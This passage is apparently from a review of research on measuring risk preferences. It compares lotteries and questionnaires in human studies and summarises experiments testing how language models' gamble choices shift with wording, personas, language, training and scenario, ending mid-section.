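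Different instruments can also lead to different conclusions about the same event. In *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19*, Zhang and Palma (2022) tested 322 American online workers, one group in February 2020 and three more after the national emergency declaration in March. The participants played the balloon task, chose from a menu of six gambles, and completed DOSPERT and the Sensation Seeking Scale, a questionnaire about seeking thrills and new experiences. The balloon task and the total DOSPERT score correlated at 0.084, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. The two questionnaires correlated at 0.688, though this may be partly because both ask about adventurous sports.

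In the balloon task, men pumped about 11 fewer times per balloon after the declaration, while women hardly changed. Neither sex changed its choices on the menu. Total DOSPERT scores also held steady, but women's scores fell in the social domain, mainly on two items about careers. For one of these, respondents rate how likely they are to start a new career in their mid-thirties. Many companies were freezing hiring at the time, so a lower rating could reflect worse job prospects rather than a changed attitude to risk.

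Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, analysed 39 measures from the same 1,507 people as Pedroni and colleagues. They looked for a general factor, a single underlying score that would account for what the measures have in common. According to Zhang and Palma, this factor accounted for about half of the explained variation, and factors for particular domains accounted for the other half. The general factor showed up mostly in the questionnaires and much less in the choice tasks. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, report that the choice tasks correlated with one another at less than 0.10 and with the questionnaires at less than 0.06. These are presumably typical values, because some pairs of tasks in the same sample had correlations as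 high as 0.34.

People therefore seem to have a general attitude to risk, at least in how they describe themselves, but lotteries hardly measure it. Results from surveys of the general population are similar. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) tested 4,282 Dutch residents in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, a paper from the Dutch pension research network Netspar. They also summarise earlier surveys by Galizzi and colleagues (2016) in Britain and by Menkhoff and Sakha (2017) in rural Thailand. The table gives the correlations before any correction for error.

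| Study | People | Between choice tasks | Between self-reports | Choice task with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedroni and colleagues | 1,507 | 0.06 to 0.34 | – | – |
| Holzmeister and Stefan | 198 | 0.22 to 0.37 | – | – |
| Zhang and Palma | 322 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.08 to 0.14 |
| Galizzi and colleagues | 661 | 0.12 to 0.19 | 0.42 to 0.62 | −0.02 to 0.17 |
| Menkhoff and Sakha | 760 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.09 to 0.36 | −0.01 to 0.20 |
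| Bokern and colleagues | 4,282 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.07 to 0.26 |

Zhu and colleagues cite 0.5 as the usual minimum for two tests meant to measure the same thing. No pair of different choice tasks in the table reaches it.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the tasks reward risk. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, give the example of someone who always picks the gamble with the higher expected value. Given a choice between an even chance of $85 or $20 and an even chance of $60 or $40, this person takes the first gamble, because it averages $52.50 and the other averages $50. If the payoffs are changed to $80 or $20 for the first gamble and $65 or $40 for the second, the averages become $50 and $52.50, and the same person takes the second. Counting risky choices would make this person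 look bold on a test made of the first kind of pair and cautious on a test made of the second.

Real instruments differ in the same way. The riskier option tends to be more profitable on Holt and Laury's list, but less profitable in a version of the Columbia Card Task where players decide in advance how many cards to turn over. Olschewski and colleagues reanalysed the data from Frey's 1,507 participants and found that people with better working memory took more risk in the balloon task and less in the card task. Someone good at calculating could therefore rank among the boldest people on one instrument and among the most cautious on another, with the same attitude to risk.

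### What happens when the stakes rise

Most real decisions involve more money than an experimenter can hand out. Holt and Laury's participants changed their choices when every payoff was scaled up by the same factor, which people with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) would not do. At the highest stakes, 90 times the original payoffs, the safe option paid $180 or $144 and the risky option paid $346.50 or $9.

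With the original payoffs, participants made 5.2 safe choices on average. When the money was real, the average rose to 6.0 at 20 times the original payoffs and to 7.2 at 90 times. This moved the average participant from "slightly risk averse" to "very risk averse" on Holt and Laury's scale. The share who were risk-averse to any degree rose from 66% with the original payoffs to 81% at 20 times.

Holt and Laury also used hypothetical payoffs. When these were 20 times the original amounts, participants made 4.9 safe choices on average and only 56% were risk-averse. People evidently didn't foresee how cautious they would be once they could really lose the larger prize.

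Higher stakes may change how cautious people are more than they change how people rank by caution. In the British survey by Galizzi and colleagues, two price lists with different stakes correlated at 0.67, far above any correlation between different choice tasks in the table. A list with small payoffs might therefore help a pension fund tell its more cautious members from its bolder ones, but it would be a poor way to estimate how much return any of them would give up to protect their savings.

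### How much disagreement comes from measurement error

Correlations between noisy measurements understate the true relationship. If two people differ in their attitude to risk but both answer carelessly, their scores may not show the difference, and a second careless test may reverse it. Psychologists call this effect attenuation and calculate it as follows:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

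Here a test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from stable differences between people rather than random error. If the true correlation between two tests is 0.5 and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.27, so a moderate relationship looks weak. To correct for this, Zhu and colleagues divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

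The choice tasks are noisy enough to weaken the correlations between them considerably. Zhu and colleagues report that when Frey and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks after six months, the two sets of scores correlated at between 0.29 and 0.63. With reliabilities near the bottom of that range, two tasks could agree strongly and still show a correlation of only 0.34. But noise can't hide strong agreement between the most weakly correlated pairs. Even if both tasks had a reliability of 0.29, an observed correlation of 0.06 would imply a true one of only about 0.21.

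Bokern and colleagues had their participants answer two versions of most instruments so that they could correct for error directly. A random slip on one version is unlikely to recur on the other, so they counted only what the two versions shared. This correction raised the correlations between price lists of different designs from 0.29–0.45 to 0.60–0.88, which means that much of the apparent disagreement between the lists was noise.

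Correcting for measurement error made less difference when the instruments were of different kinds. One choice task asked participants to divide €75 between an earlier, certain payment and a later one that might not arrive. Its correlations with the price lists rose from about 0.2 to 0.30–0.39. Correlations between choice tasks and self-reports rose from 0.07–0.26 to 0.11–0.39, while those between different self-reports rose from 0.35–0.62 to 0.53–0.94. *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample* compares three methods and likewise attributes part, but not all, of their disagreement to error from the mechanics of each task.

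The correction assumes that the errors in the two versions are unrelated. Bokern and colleagues gave all their price lists in one session, so someone who misread the first list could have misread the others in the same way. The method would count that shared mistake as part of the person's attitude. The corrected correlations between price lists may therefore be somewhat too high, and they show only that people respond similarly from one price list to another, not whether those responses are related to behaviour elsewhere.

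### Predicting behaviour outside the test

Bokern and colleagues linked their participants' scores to official records of savings, investments, debt and self-employment, and asked participants how closely they had followed pandemic advice on distancing and handwashing. Every self-report had a statistically significant association with at least six of the resulting seven kinds of behaviour, while no choice task had one with more than three. The associations with choice tasks also tended to be small, even after correcting for error.

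For example, 30% of the households owned stocks or bonds. After correction for error, people whose stated willingness to take financial risks was one standard deviation higher were 11 percentage points more likely to be in this group. The lists of gambles in the choice tasks are harder to understand than a question about oneself, but Bokern and colleagues found little evidence that this explained the difference. About 80% of participants completed the price lists without any obvious mistake.

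The financial records date from January 2020, but the participants answered the questions in May and June, so these results are not strictly forecasts. Someone who already owned shares may have called themselves willing to take financial risks because they owned them.

Other studies found much weaker relationships, even for self-reports. *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk…?* (Charness, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) tested 1,122 people from a representative Dutch sample, using four choice tasks, including Holt and Laury's list, and survey questions about risk in general and in finance. According to Bokern and colleagues, most of the measures correlated with how people behaved in other laboratory tasks, and the simpler ones correlated more strongly. But none of them, including the survey questions, was significantly associated with any of six financial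 and occupational behaviours that participants reported from their own lives.

Charness and colleagues split their 1,122 participants among different methods, so each method was tested on far fewer people and the study could easily have missed a weak relationship. Participants also reported their own behaviour, which adds errors of memory that official records avoid. Galizzi and colleagues, in Britain, and Menkhoff and Sakha, in Thailand, also relied on reported behaviour. No measure was related to more than two of the eight behaviours in the British study or three of the eleven in the Thai study. The study by Bokern and colleagues has a larger sample and better records of behaviour, and it is good evidence that self-reports predict behaviour better than choice tasks. The other results suggest that this advantage can be too small to detect in a sample of several hundred.

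Research on health can test lotteries more fairly, because the prizes can be health instead of money. Yang, Roope and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting risk preferences that predict risky health behavior*, surveyed 4,000 British adults. Respondents chose between a moderate illness for certain and a gamble that would leave them in full health or with a worse illness. They also rated their willingness to take risks with their health from 0 to 10. Yang and colleagues could use the lottery answers of only 2,612 people, because the rest had not ranked the three states of health in the intended order.

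Among those 2,612, answers to the direct question were significantly related to heavy drinking, smoking and failing to finish a course of antibiotics, while lottery choices were at best weakly related to any of them. Yang and colleagues put both measures on the same scale and adjusted for personality, income and other characteristics. The direct question's coefficient for heavy drinking was then about three times as large as the lottery's.

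The lottery answers also changed with the layout of the screen. Half of the respondents saw the gamble on the left as "Option 1", and the other half saw it on the right as "Option 2". Those who saw it on the left took more risk, and how well the lottery appeared to predict behaviour differed between the two groups. The same swap had no detectable effect when Yang and colleagues asked whether people preferred bananas or oranges. People already know which fruit they like, but they may have to decide about an unfamiliar gamble on the spot, so the position of an option can affect their choice.

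Earlier studies that used Holt and Laury's list with money prizes had done no better. Yang and colleagues cite one that found only weak evidence linking choices on the list to smoking, heavy drinking and not wearing a seat belt, and another that found the list did not predict risky health behaviour. The main exception is a study of French general practitioners, in which a lottery about treatments predicted about as well as a direct question. Doctors choose between treatments at work, so this lottery was much closer to decisions they had made before.

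### Why a simple question can work

Perhaps surprisingly, a question with no money attached does better than a paid choice. In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) asked 3,493 people in two German surveys to rate, from 0 to 10, how prepared they generally were to take risks. The respondents then explained what they had been thinking of, and 2,510 gave enough detail to analyse.

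Respondents wrote mostly about investments, relationships, traffic and careers. They tended to choose risks that people take voluntarily and can control, and nobody mentioned air pollution. Among those who described an identifiable risk, 53% clearly wrote about one they had taken and only 2% about one they had avoided. The question thus prompts people to think about important decisions in their own lives, whereas a lottery shows how they handle one unfamiliar problem for a few euros.

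People also know things about these decisions that an observer does not. Suppose two people leave secure jobs to start companies, one because the chance of success seems worth the risk and the other because the employer is about to close. An economist with access to their tax records would see the same risk in both cases. Arslan and colleagues argue that people take such reasons into account when they judge their own willingness to take risks.

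As a test of whether the memories were informative, other people read the explanations and guessed each writer's rating. Their guesses correlated with the actual ratings at 0.27, and the readers agreed fairly well with one another. The explanations therefore contain some of the information behind a rating, though far from all of it. Respondents wrote them after giving the rating, so some may have looked for memories that fitted it.

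This explanation is also why we shouldn't assume that the human result holds for language models. A person who answers 7 can draw on years of their own decisions, and the same person will make the next one. A model may have no such record, because its training text mostly describes risks that other people took, and it may start a conversation without access to anything it did in earlier ones. Its 7 could reflect how people usually answer the question, or how its developers trained it to describe itself. Giving the model a log of its own past trades before asking would make its situation more like that of the German respondents.

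Lotteries' poor record of predicting people's behaviour may not carry over to language models either. Some of that poor record comes from random error, which a tester can average out in a model by repeating the question. A model might also use the same calculation for an investment as for a ladder of tokens. Its lottery answers would then predict its investments better than a person's lottery answers predict theirs.

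## Experiments that change the wording or the instrument

If a language model used one calculation for every gamble, rewording a gamble would not change its choice, and different tests of risk-taking would give it similar profiles. Researchers have tested the first prediction by presenting the same gamble in several ways, and the second by giving one model several tests and comparing the results. Much of this work used small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), or larger models that newer ones have since replaced.

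### Stated odds and past payoffs

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same three choices:

- a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000 or 3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4

The researchers presented each pair of options as gains and as losses, and swapped the order of the options. They asked the model to give either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical argument. Some prompts gave the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option and left the model to work out which was better. This made 324 questions per model, and each model answered every question ten times.

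For each version of a question, Ge and colleagues recorded how often a model picked a given option, then correlated these rates with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected value. The large commercial models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which their developers trained to reason through problems step by step, had correlations between 0.86 and 1. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues call conversational models, had correlations below 0.5.

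Changing the order of the options, switching from gains to losses and asking for an explanation all had large effects on the conversational models but little effect on the reasoning models. Most conversational models came closer to expected value when they had to add one sentence of explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of this improvement. The human participants were about as steady as the reasoning models when the order or framing changed, although their choices were only weakly correlated with expected value (0.14).

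Replacing the odds with a list of past payoffs moved every commercial model's choices away from expected value. The change was modest for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. People's choices came closer to expected value. A model given a list has to count and average the payoffs before it can weigh any risk, so a worse choice may reflect poor arithmetic rather than a different attitude to risk. The conversational models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, which fits this explanation because a longer list gives a better estimate of the odds.

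Training in mathematical reasoning led the smaller open models to follow expected value more closely when the prompt stated the odds. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, followed it closely, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the conversational model from the same family, did not. But most of the small reasoning models lost much of this advantage when the prompt gave a history of outcomes instead of the odds. A pension fund's manager usually has a history of returns and no stated odds, so a good result on stated odds would be weak evidence of how such a model invests.

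Three pairs of gambles are also a coarse test of risk attitude. When the gambles involve gains, anyone with a CRRA coefficient between about −0.24 and 0.27 makes the same three choices as a risk-neutral person. That range runs from "risk loving" to "slightly risk averse" on Holt and Laury's scale. The reasoning models were steady and close to risk-neutral, but the experiment can't show how close.

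### Language, personas and answer formats

Translating a prompt should not change the gamble it describes. Song and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, answer as respondents to earlier surveys in Hong Kong and Nanjing, once with English prompts and once with Chinese prompts. Each prompt gave the age, gender, education, income and city of one real respondent. The models answered each lottery question three times, and the researchers kept the majority answer. The table shows the average CRRA coefficients.

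| Survey | Real respondents | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong (997 people) | 0.77 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Nanjing (145 people) | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The Nanjing survey used Holt and Laury's own payoffs. On their scale, switching the prompt to Chinese moved GPT-4o from "slightly risk averse" to "very risk averse". For a 50/50 gamble between 5 and 15 tokens, that shift would raise the risk premium from about 5% to about 13%. The shifts in the other three comparisons were much smaller. In all four, the Chinese prompt moved the model's answers further from those of the real respondents, most of whom had answered in Chinese.

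Song and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on English text miss cultural cues in Chinese. But they used only one translation, so a phrase in it might have caused the shift instead. Both models are also out of date, so the GPT-4o result in Nanjing is better treated as proof that language can matter than as an estimate of how much it matters now.

A persona, meaning a description of someone the model should play, has a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues gave the Grable and Lytton questionnaire to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its average score was 22.7 out of a maximum of 47 with a plain prompt. The average fell to 15.9 when the prompt described someone cautious, such as a retiree on a fixed income, and rose to 44.6 for someone bold, such as a venture capitalist. The effect was weaker in models without instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests.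 A model that acts for clients should respond to personas in this way, but its questionnaire score then depends on the prompt as much as on the model.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) varied the persona, the conversation layout and the answer format. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one task, a model divides 100 points between two accounts that are equally likely to pay out, but only one of them will. A point is worth more in one account than in the other, and the exchange rates change over 25 rounds. The researchers ran each condition 100 times and measured rationality as how well the 25 choices fit maximising a single utility function. The models also played other games, including a version of the bomb task that Holzmeister and Stefan used.

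Personas such as occupations changed the models' preferences but not their rationality. A model can thus be perfectly consistent both as a nurse and as a trader, yet take different risks in each role. Putting all 25 rounds into one prompt, instead of asking them one at a time, made the two small models less rational but did not affect the two larger ones. Replacing free answers with multiple choice also made the small models less rational and changed all four models' answers in about half of the games.

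Wang, Yao and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments and found that they differed in the randomness setting, the answer format and whether a model saw its earlier answers. Two studies may therefore reach opposite conclusions about a model's attitude to risk just because they used different formats. Only four of the 12 experiments reported how often models gave invalid answers.

### The St. Petersburg game

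The experiments above change how a gamble looks. Another approach is to change its structure slightly and check whether a model's answer changes in a sensible way. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with the St. Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle. A player flips a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected value (a half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), and there are infinitely many possible results, so the expected value is infinite. Yet people offer only small amounts to play.

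Huang and colleagues asked 28 models for the most they would pay. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and others released in early 2026. The researchers tested them at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At the lower temperature, 25 models named a finite amount, with a median of $20. At the higher one, 26 did, with a median of $10. These bids look like those a cautious person would make.

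Small changes to the game removed this appearance. When the researchers limited the game to 20 flips, the expected value fell from infinity to $21, and at the higher temperature 26 of the 28 models bid that amount. At least 11 models must therefore have bid $10 or less for the unlimited game and about $21 for the shortened one, although the shortened game never pays more and sometimes pays less.

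No single level of risk aversion explains both bids. If we treat the bid as a certainty equivalent, $10 for the unlimited game implies a CRRA coefficient of about 0.22. A chooser with that coefficient would value the shortened game at about $9.50, but the bid was $21, which implies a coefficient of zero. More likely, the models calculated the expected value when it was finite and otherwise gave a plausible number. That number may even have come from the prompt, which gave 10, 20 and 100 as example dollar amounts. The two median bids were $10 and $20.

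Huang and colleagues also tested prompts that said how much money the player had, and the original bids would not have predicted the results. In one version, the models were told that they had $10,000 and would play 100 times at the same price. Between 13 and 15 models, depending on the temperature, bid $100 per game, which commits the whole $10,000. A player who did this would recover the $10,000 less than 3% of the time, because that almost always takes a single prize of at least $8,192. When the prompt mentioned only that the player had $100 or $10,000, 13 models bid nearly the full amount.

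Changing the player's job had little systematic effect. The researchers described the player as a sorter of farm produce (regional average pay of about $37,000 a year), a nurse (about $119,000) or a computer systems manager (about $235,000). Only four to six models bid more as pay rose. The rest bid the same for all three jobs or changed their bids in no clear order.

Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt made the results a little more human-like. At the lower temperature, the number that Huang and colleagues classed as human-like rose from 13 to 27 out of 112, but 73 of the 112 stayed in the same class as before. In a comparison of Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, the tuning lowered about half of the bids but again left the pattern across variations mostly unchanged.

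Huang and colleagues did not run the same variations on people. They based their definition of a human-like response on earlier research, so the counts of human-like results are less secure than the contradiction between the two bids, which needs no human comparison. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, and such reasoning might have kept those models from paying more for less.

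### One model, several instruments

In studies of people, the results of lotteries and questionnaires barely agree. Wang and colleagues made the fullest comparison for language models, testing six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all now superseded. The table shows each model's Grable and Lytton score, the utility function that best fitted its lottery choices, and the share of new choices that the function predicted correctly. Guessing would get 50%.

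| Model | Questionnaire score | Best-fitting utility function | New choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | Epstein–Zin | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | Epstein–Zin | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | CRRA | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | CRRA | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | Epstein–Zin | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | expo-power | 60% |

All six models score "average" on the questionnaire, but they differ much more in the lotteries. The two best-predicted models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, have fitted risk-aversion coefficients of 3.53 and 0.56. For a 50/50 gamble between 5 and 15 tokens, the Llama model would give up about 36% of the expected value to avoid the risk, and the Qwen model about 8%. Yet the Llama model has the higher questionnaire score, which is supposed to mean that it tolerates more risk.

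Wang and colleagues take the different functions in the table as a sign that the models decide in different ways, but the functions differ less than their names suggest. Economists designed the Epstein–Zin function for choices over time, where it separates dislike of risk from willingness to wait. A single lottery involves no waiting, so Wang and colleagues' version ranks lotteries almost exactly as a CRRA function with the same coefficient would. If an Epstein–Zin function predicts 94% of the Llama model's choices, some CRRA function should predict about as many, but the best one they found predicted 56%.

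The likely reason is how the fit handles noise. The random utility model assumes that choices become more regular as the gap in utility grows. Suppose one lottery offers an even chance of $100 or $200, and another offers a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. With a coefficient of 3.53, their certainty equivalents differ by about $3. Epstein–Zin utility is measured on a scale close to dollars, so the fit can detect this gap. In CRRA units the gap is about one ten-millionth, which the fit treats as no difference. Wang and colleagues also set the fitting procedure to favor CRRA coefficients near zero, which would have pulled the estimate away from 3.53. If a supplier reports that two models have "different utility functions", the difference might be only in the units.

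The published figures probably also contain an error. For six of the seven functions tested on lotteries with unequal expected values, the accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are identical to two decimal places, which is very unlikely for two models with different training. Comparisons that involve either model, including the one with the Llama model above, may therefore be unreliable.

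Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, compared three instruments by having two models play or judge 400 invented people, half men and half women, aged 20 to 60. None of the questions were about the models themselves. The models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, were again small and superseded.

The easiest task was to label each person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The Llama model labelled 44% of the men risk-loving but 4% of the women, and labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse. In the next task, the model played the person and divided $10 between American shares and government bonds. It put an average of $6.33 into shares when playing a man and $5.11 when playing a woman. It also gave older people less risk-loving labels and less risky portfolios than younger people. The OLMo model showed the same patterns.

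In the hardest task, the models made a list of choices between a gamble and sure amounts, and Liu and colleagues used these choices to estimate the parameters of prospect theory. The differences between people disappeared in this task. The exponent for risky gains (1 is neutral, higher is risk-seeking) was 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women in the Llama model, and 1.005 for both in the OLMo model. The Llama model had described nearly all the women as risk-averse, but it made slightly risk-seeking choices for them.

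Liu and colleagues suggest that the models could not maintain a persona during a complex task. A simpler explanation, at least for the OLMo model, is that the prompt stated the gamble's expected value. A model that compared each sure amount with this figure would appear risk-neutral for every persona. Either way, a bank that checked such a model by asking it to classify clients would not learn how it chooses for them.

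### When a fitted coefficient means something

When even the best function predicts a model's choices badly, its fitted coefficient does not describe the model, just as the slope of a straight line does not describe a scattered cloud of points.

The trouble is easiest to see when choices are random. If b, the measure of how closely choices follow utility, is near zero, the random utility model predicts about a 50% chance of choosing any lottery, so every risk coefficient fits about equally well. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose based on past payoffs, Ge and colleagues estimated a b of 0.01 for gains and a curvature equivalent to a CRRA coefficient of −47. Someone with that coefficient would turn down 19 certain tokens for an even chance of 20 or nothing. The estimate was this extreme because the model's choices among gains were close to random and barely constrained the coefficient, not because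 the model was that reckless.

A model can also follow a regular rule that has nothing to do with utility. If it always picked the option listed first, it would make ten safe choices on Holt and Laury's list and be classified as "stay in bed". If the tester swapped the columns, it would make no safe choices and be classified as "highly risk loving". A tester can tell such a rule from noise by repeating the questions. If the model gives the same answers every time but no utility function predicts them, it is following some other rule. If its answers vary between runs, even the right utility function could not predict them well.

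Qwen2.5-7B is an intermediate case. The best function that Wang and colleagues tried predicted 75% of its new choices. The model's estimated coefficient is 0.66, but the plausible range runs from 0.28 ("slightly risk averse") to 1.19 ("highly risk averse").

A good fit is necessary but not sufficient for inferring a model's attitude to risk from the curvature of the fitted function. When the odds were stated, the functions that Ge and colleagues fitted to GPT-5.1 and to Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open reasoning model, both matched the models' choices almost perfectly. The curvature corresponds to a CRRA coefficient of 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and −0.33 for Olmo, so the first looks faintly cautious and the second risk-loving. Yet on all three pairs, both functions imply the choices that maximise expected value. The functions also include a parameter for distorting probabilities, and its effect and that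 of the curvature can offset each other.

The human data have the same problem. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to their participants' choices with stated odds, and the versions fitted about equally well. One implied a coefficient of 0.13, which is "risk neutral" on Holt and Laury's scale, and the other implied 0.96, which is "very risk averse". Ge and colleagues warn against reading the parameters as precise estimates. More varied gambles would separate the versions, because a coefficient estimated from a narrow range of choices is less informative.

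### Does training on lotteries change other answers?

Comparing instruments shows whether their scores agree. A stronger test is to change a model's behaviour on one instrument and check whether its behaviour on the others changes too. If a single attitude to risk determined all the answers, training a model to gamble in lotteries should also make it give more risk-seeking answers on questionnaires.

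Wang and colleagues used a utility function to choose between pairs of lotteries and tried to make their six models choose the same way. Showing a model up to 40 worked examples in the prompt didn't help, but training did. The best training method was direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Afterwards, the models made the same choice as the utility function on 85–98% of new lottery pairs. With four options instead of two, they matched it in 71–94% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

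Training had a weaker effect on other instruments. One target function had a coefficient of −5, far beyond the risk-loving end of Holt and Laury's scale. A chooser with this coefficient values an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at 17.8 tokens. Training towards it raised the models' Grable and Lytton scores by 3 to 5 points, to between 28 and 31. Asking each model to play someone bold had raised its score by more.

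Training towards moderate risk aversion barely changed the questionnaire scores. With a target coefficient of 1, scores fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points. With a target of 0.71, two of the six models scored slightly higher, which would suggest they had become more willing to take risks. The questionnaire can detect a drastic change in how a model handles lotteries, but not the moderate adjustment a pension fund might order for its members.

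Of the trained models, Wang and colleagues gave DOSPERT only to Qwen2.5-7B, testing an untrained version and three trained ones. Training towards a coefficient of −5 raised the model's self-rated likelihood of taking financial risks, such as betting a day's income on a horse race, but changed its ratings for ethical, social, recreational and health risks much less. The training lotteries were all about money, and their effect seems to have been mostly limited to financial risks.

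The same model also rated the activities as less risky than the other versions did, so the training may have changed how it describes danger as well as how much danger it accepts. In a hospital, the changed description would be worse, because a doctor can overrule a risky recommendation but may not notice an understated risk.

The DOSPERT result is only suggestive because it comes from one small model and ten answers per item. The training was also narrow, because the models learned to produce a single letter, A or B. Training on realistic decisions with written reasons might generalize further.

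### Repeating what people have written

In some of these results, the models seem to be repeating published findings about people. Their training text includes decades of research on risk and much popular writing about cautious pensioners and reckless young men. A model could use this text to answer a question about risk without weighing any risk itself. A model that did this should answer more like a person when a question resembles published text than when it has to work out an unfamiliar gamble.

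The study by Liu and colleagues fits this prediction well. Economists have often reported that women and older people take fewer risks, and both models reproduced these findings when asked to label a person or divide $10. The differences vanished in the list of gambles, for which nobody has published the answers of, say, a 28-year-old engineer in Dubai. Wang, Yao and colleagues cite related evidence that a model playing a member of a group tends to answer as an outsider would describe that group. They trace this to the training text, where people seldom state their own demographics but often describe other people's.

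The models' bids in the St. Petersburg game show a similar contrast. Textbooks say that people will pay only a little to play, and most of the models bid little. Fewer texts discuss a version that stops after 20 flips, and nearly all the models bid the expected value in that version. Huang and colleagues list learned conventions about reasonable answers and a general habit of caution as possible causes of the low bids. Their experiment can't separate these, and the example amounts in the prompt are a third possible cause.

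Other results fit less well. Ge and colleagues based their gambles on famous ones from behavioural economics but changed the numbers so that models could not recall the answers. No commercial model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with those of the human participants, and the reasoning models resembled people least. Models that calculate expected values are evidently doing something other than copying people. Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o to imitate survey respondents in four cities, and it was more cautious than the real respondents in all of them. The distribution of its simulated attitudes also had much the same shape in each city, while the shape of the real distribution varied. If the model was drawing on writing about people, it used a generic picture of them that missed these differences between cities.

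A more direct test would give the same model a famous gamble in its original form and then a disguised version, with the same odds and the same proportions between the amounts but a new story and an invented currency. A real attitude to risk should produce the same choice in both, while recall should help only with the original. Changing the amounts and the story separately would also show which one prompts the recall. Without such a comparison, a humanlike answer to a well-known gamble is weak evidence about how a model would choose in a situation nobody has written about.

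## A benchmark that moves from abstract gambles to realistic scenarios

The experiments on wording and instruments used different models and gambles, so they can't show whether a change of wording matters more than a change of stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues measured both effects with one method. They also varied who receives the payoff and whether the choice involves tokens or something like a pension fund. Their main panel has nine recent models. Five come from American companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other four come from Chinese companies: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

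### Separating a scenario from its numbers

Every experiment uses a certainty-equivalent ladder and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The researchers fit a smooth curve to the share of choices that favor the sure option at each rung and take the point where the curve crosses 50% as the certainty equivalent.

To compare certainty equivalents in tokens, teraflops and years of life, Mikaelson and colleagues convert each one to a position between the gamble's two outcomes:

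position = (certainty equivalent − worst outcome) / (best outcome − worst outcome).

A risk-neutral chooser scores 0.5, and a risk-averse one scores lower. For example, a model that would accept as few as 14 million guaranteed users instead of an even chance of 2 million or 50 million scores (14 − 2)/(50 − 2), or 0.25.

That figure alone wouldn't show that the scenario made the model cautious, because the model might also be at 0.25 when it sees only the numbers. The researchers therefore gave each model 16 bare dollar gambles, which they call the anchor. The average payoff was $4, $20, $100 or $200, and the outcomes lay 15% to 100% above and below the average. They used the results to predict each model's baseline, which is its position on a bare gamble of a given size and spread. They subtracted this baseline from the model's position in a realistic scenario and treated the remainder as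 the scenario's effect. If a model's baseline is 0.43 and its position in the scenario is 0.25, the scenario has moved it 0.18 towards caution. They count a scenario as having an effect only if the remainder, with its margin of error, is more than half a rung from zero.

Some models were cautious even on bare gambles, with no scenario. GLM-5.2's position was about 0.34 when the average payoff was $4 and below 0.2 when it was $200. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at about 0.48 throughout. That is half a rung below neutral, the position of a model that compares averages and takes the sure amount in a tie. Mikaelson and colleagues report that nearly every model was at least slightly risk-averse overall, but these two models' results on the bare gambles show little more than how they break ties.

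### Rewording the gamble

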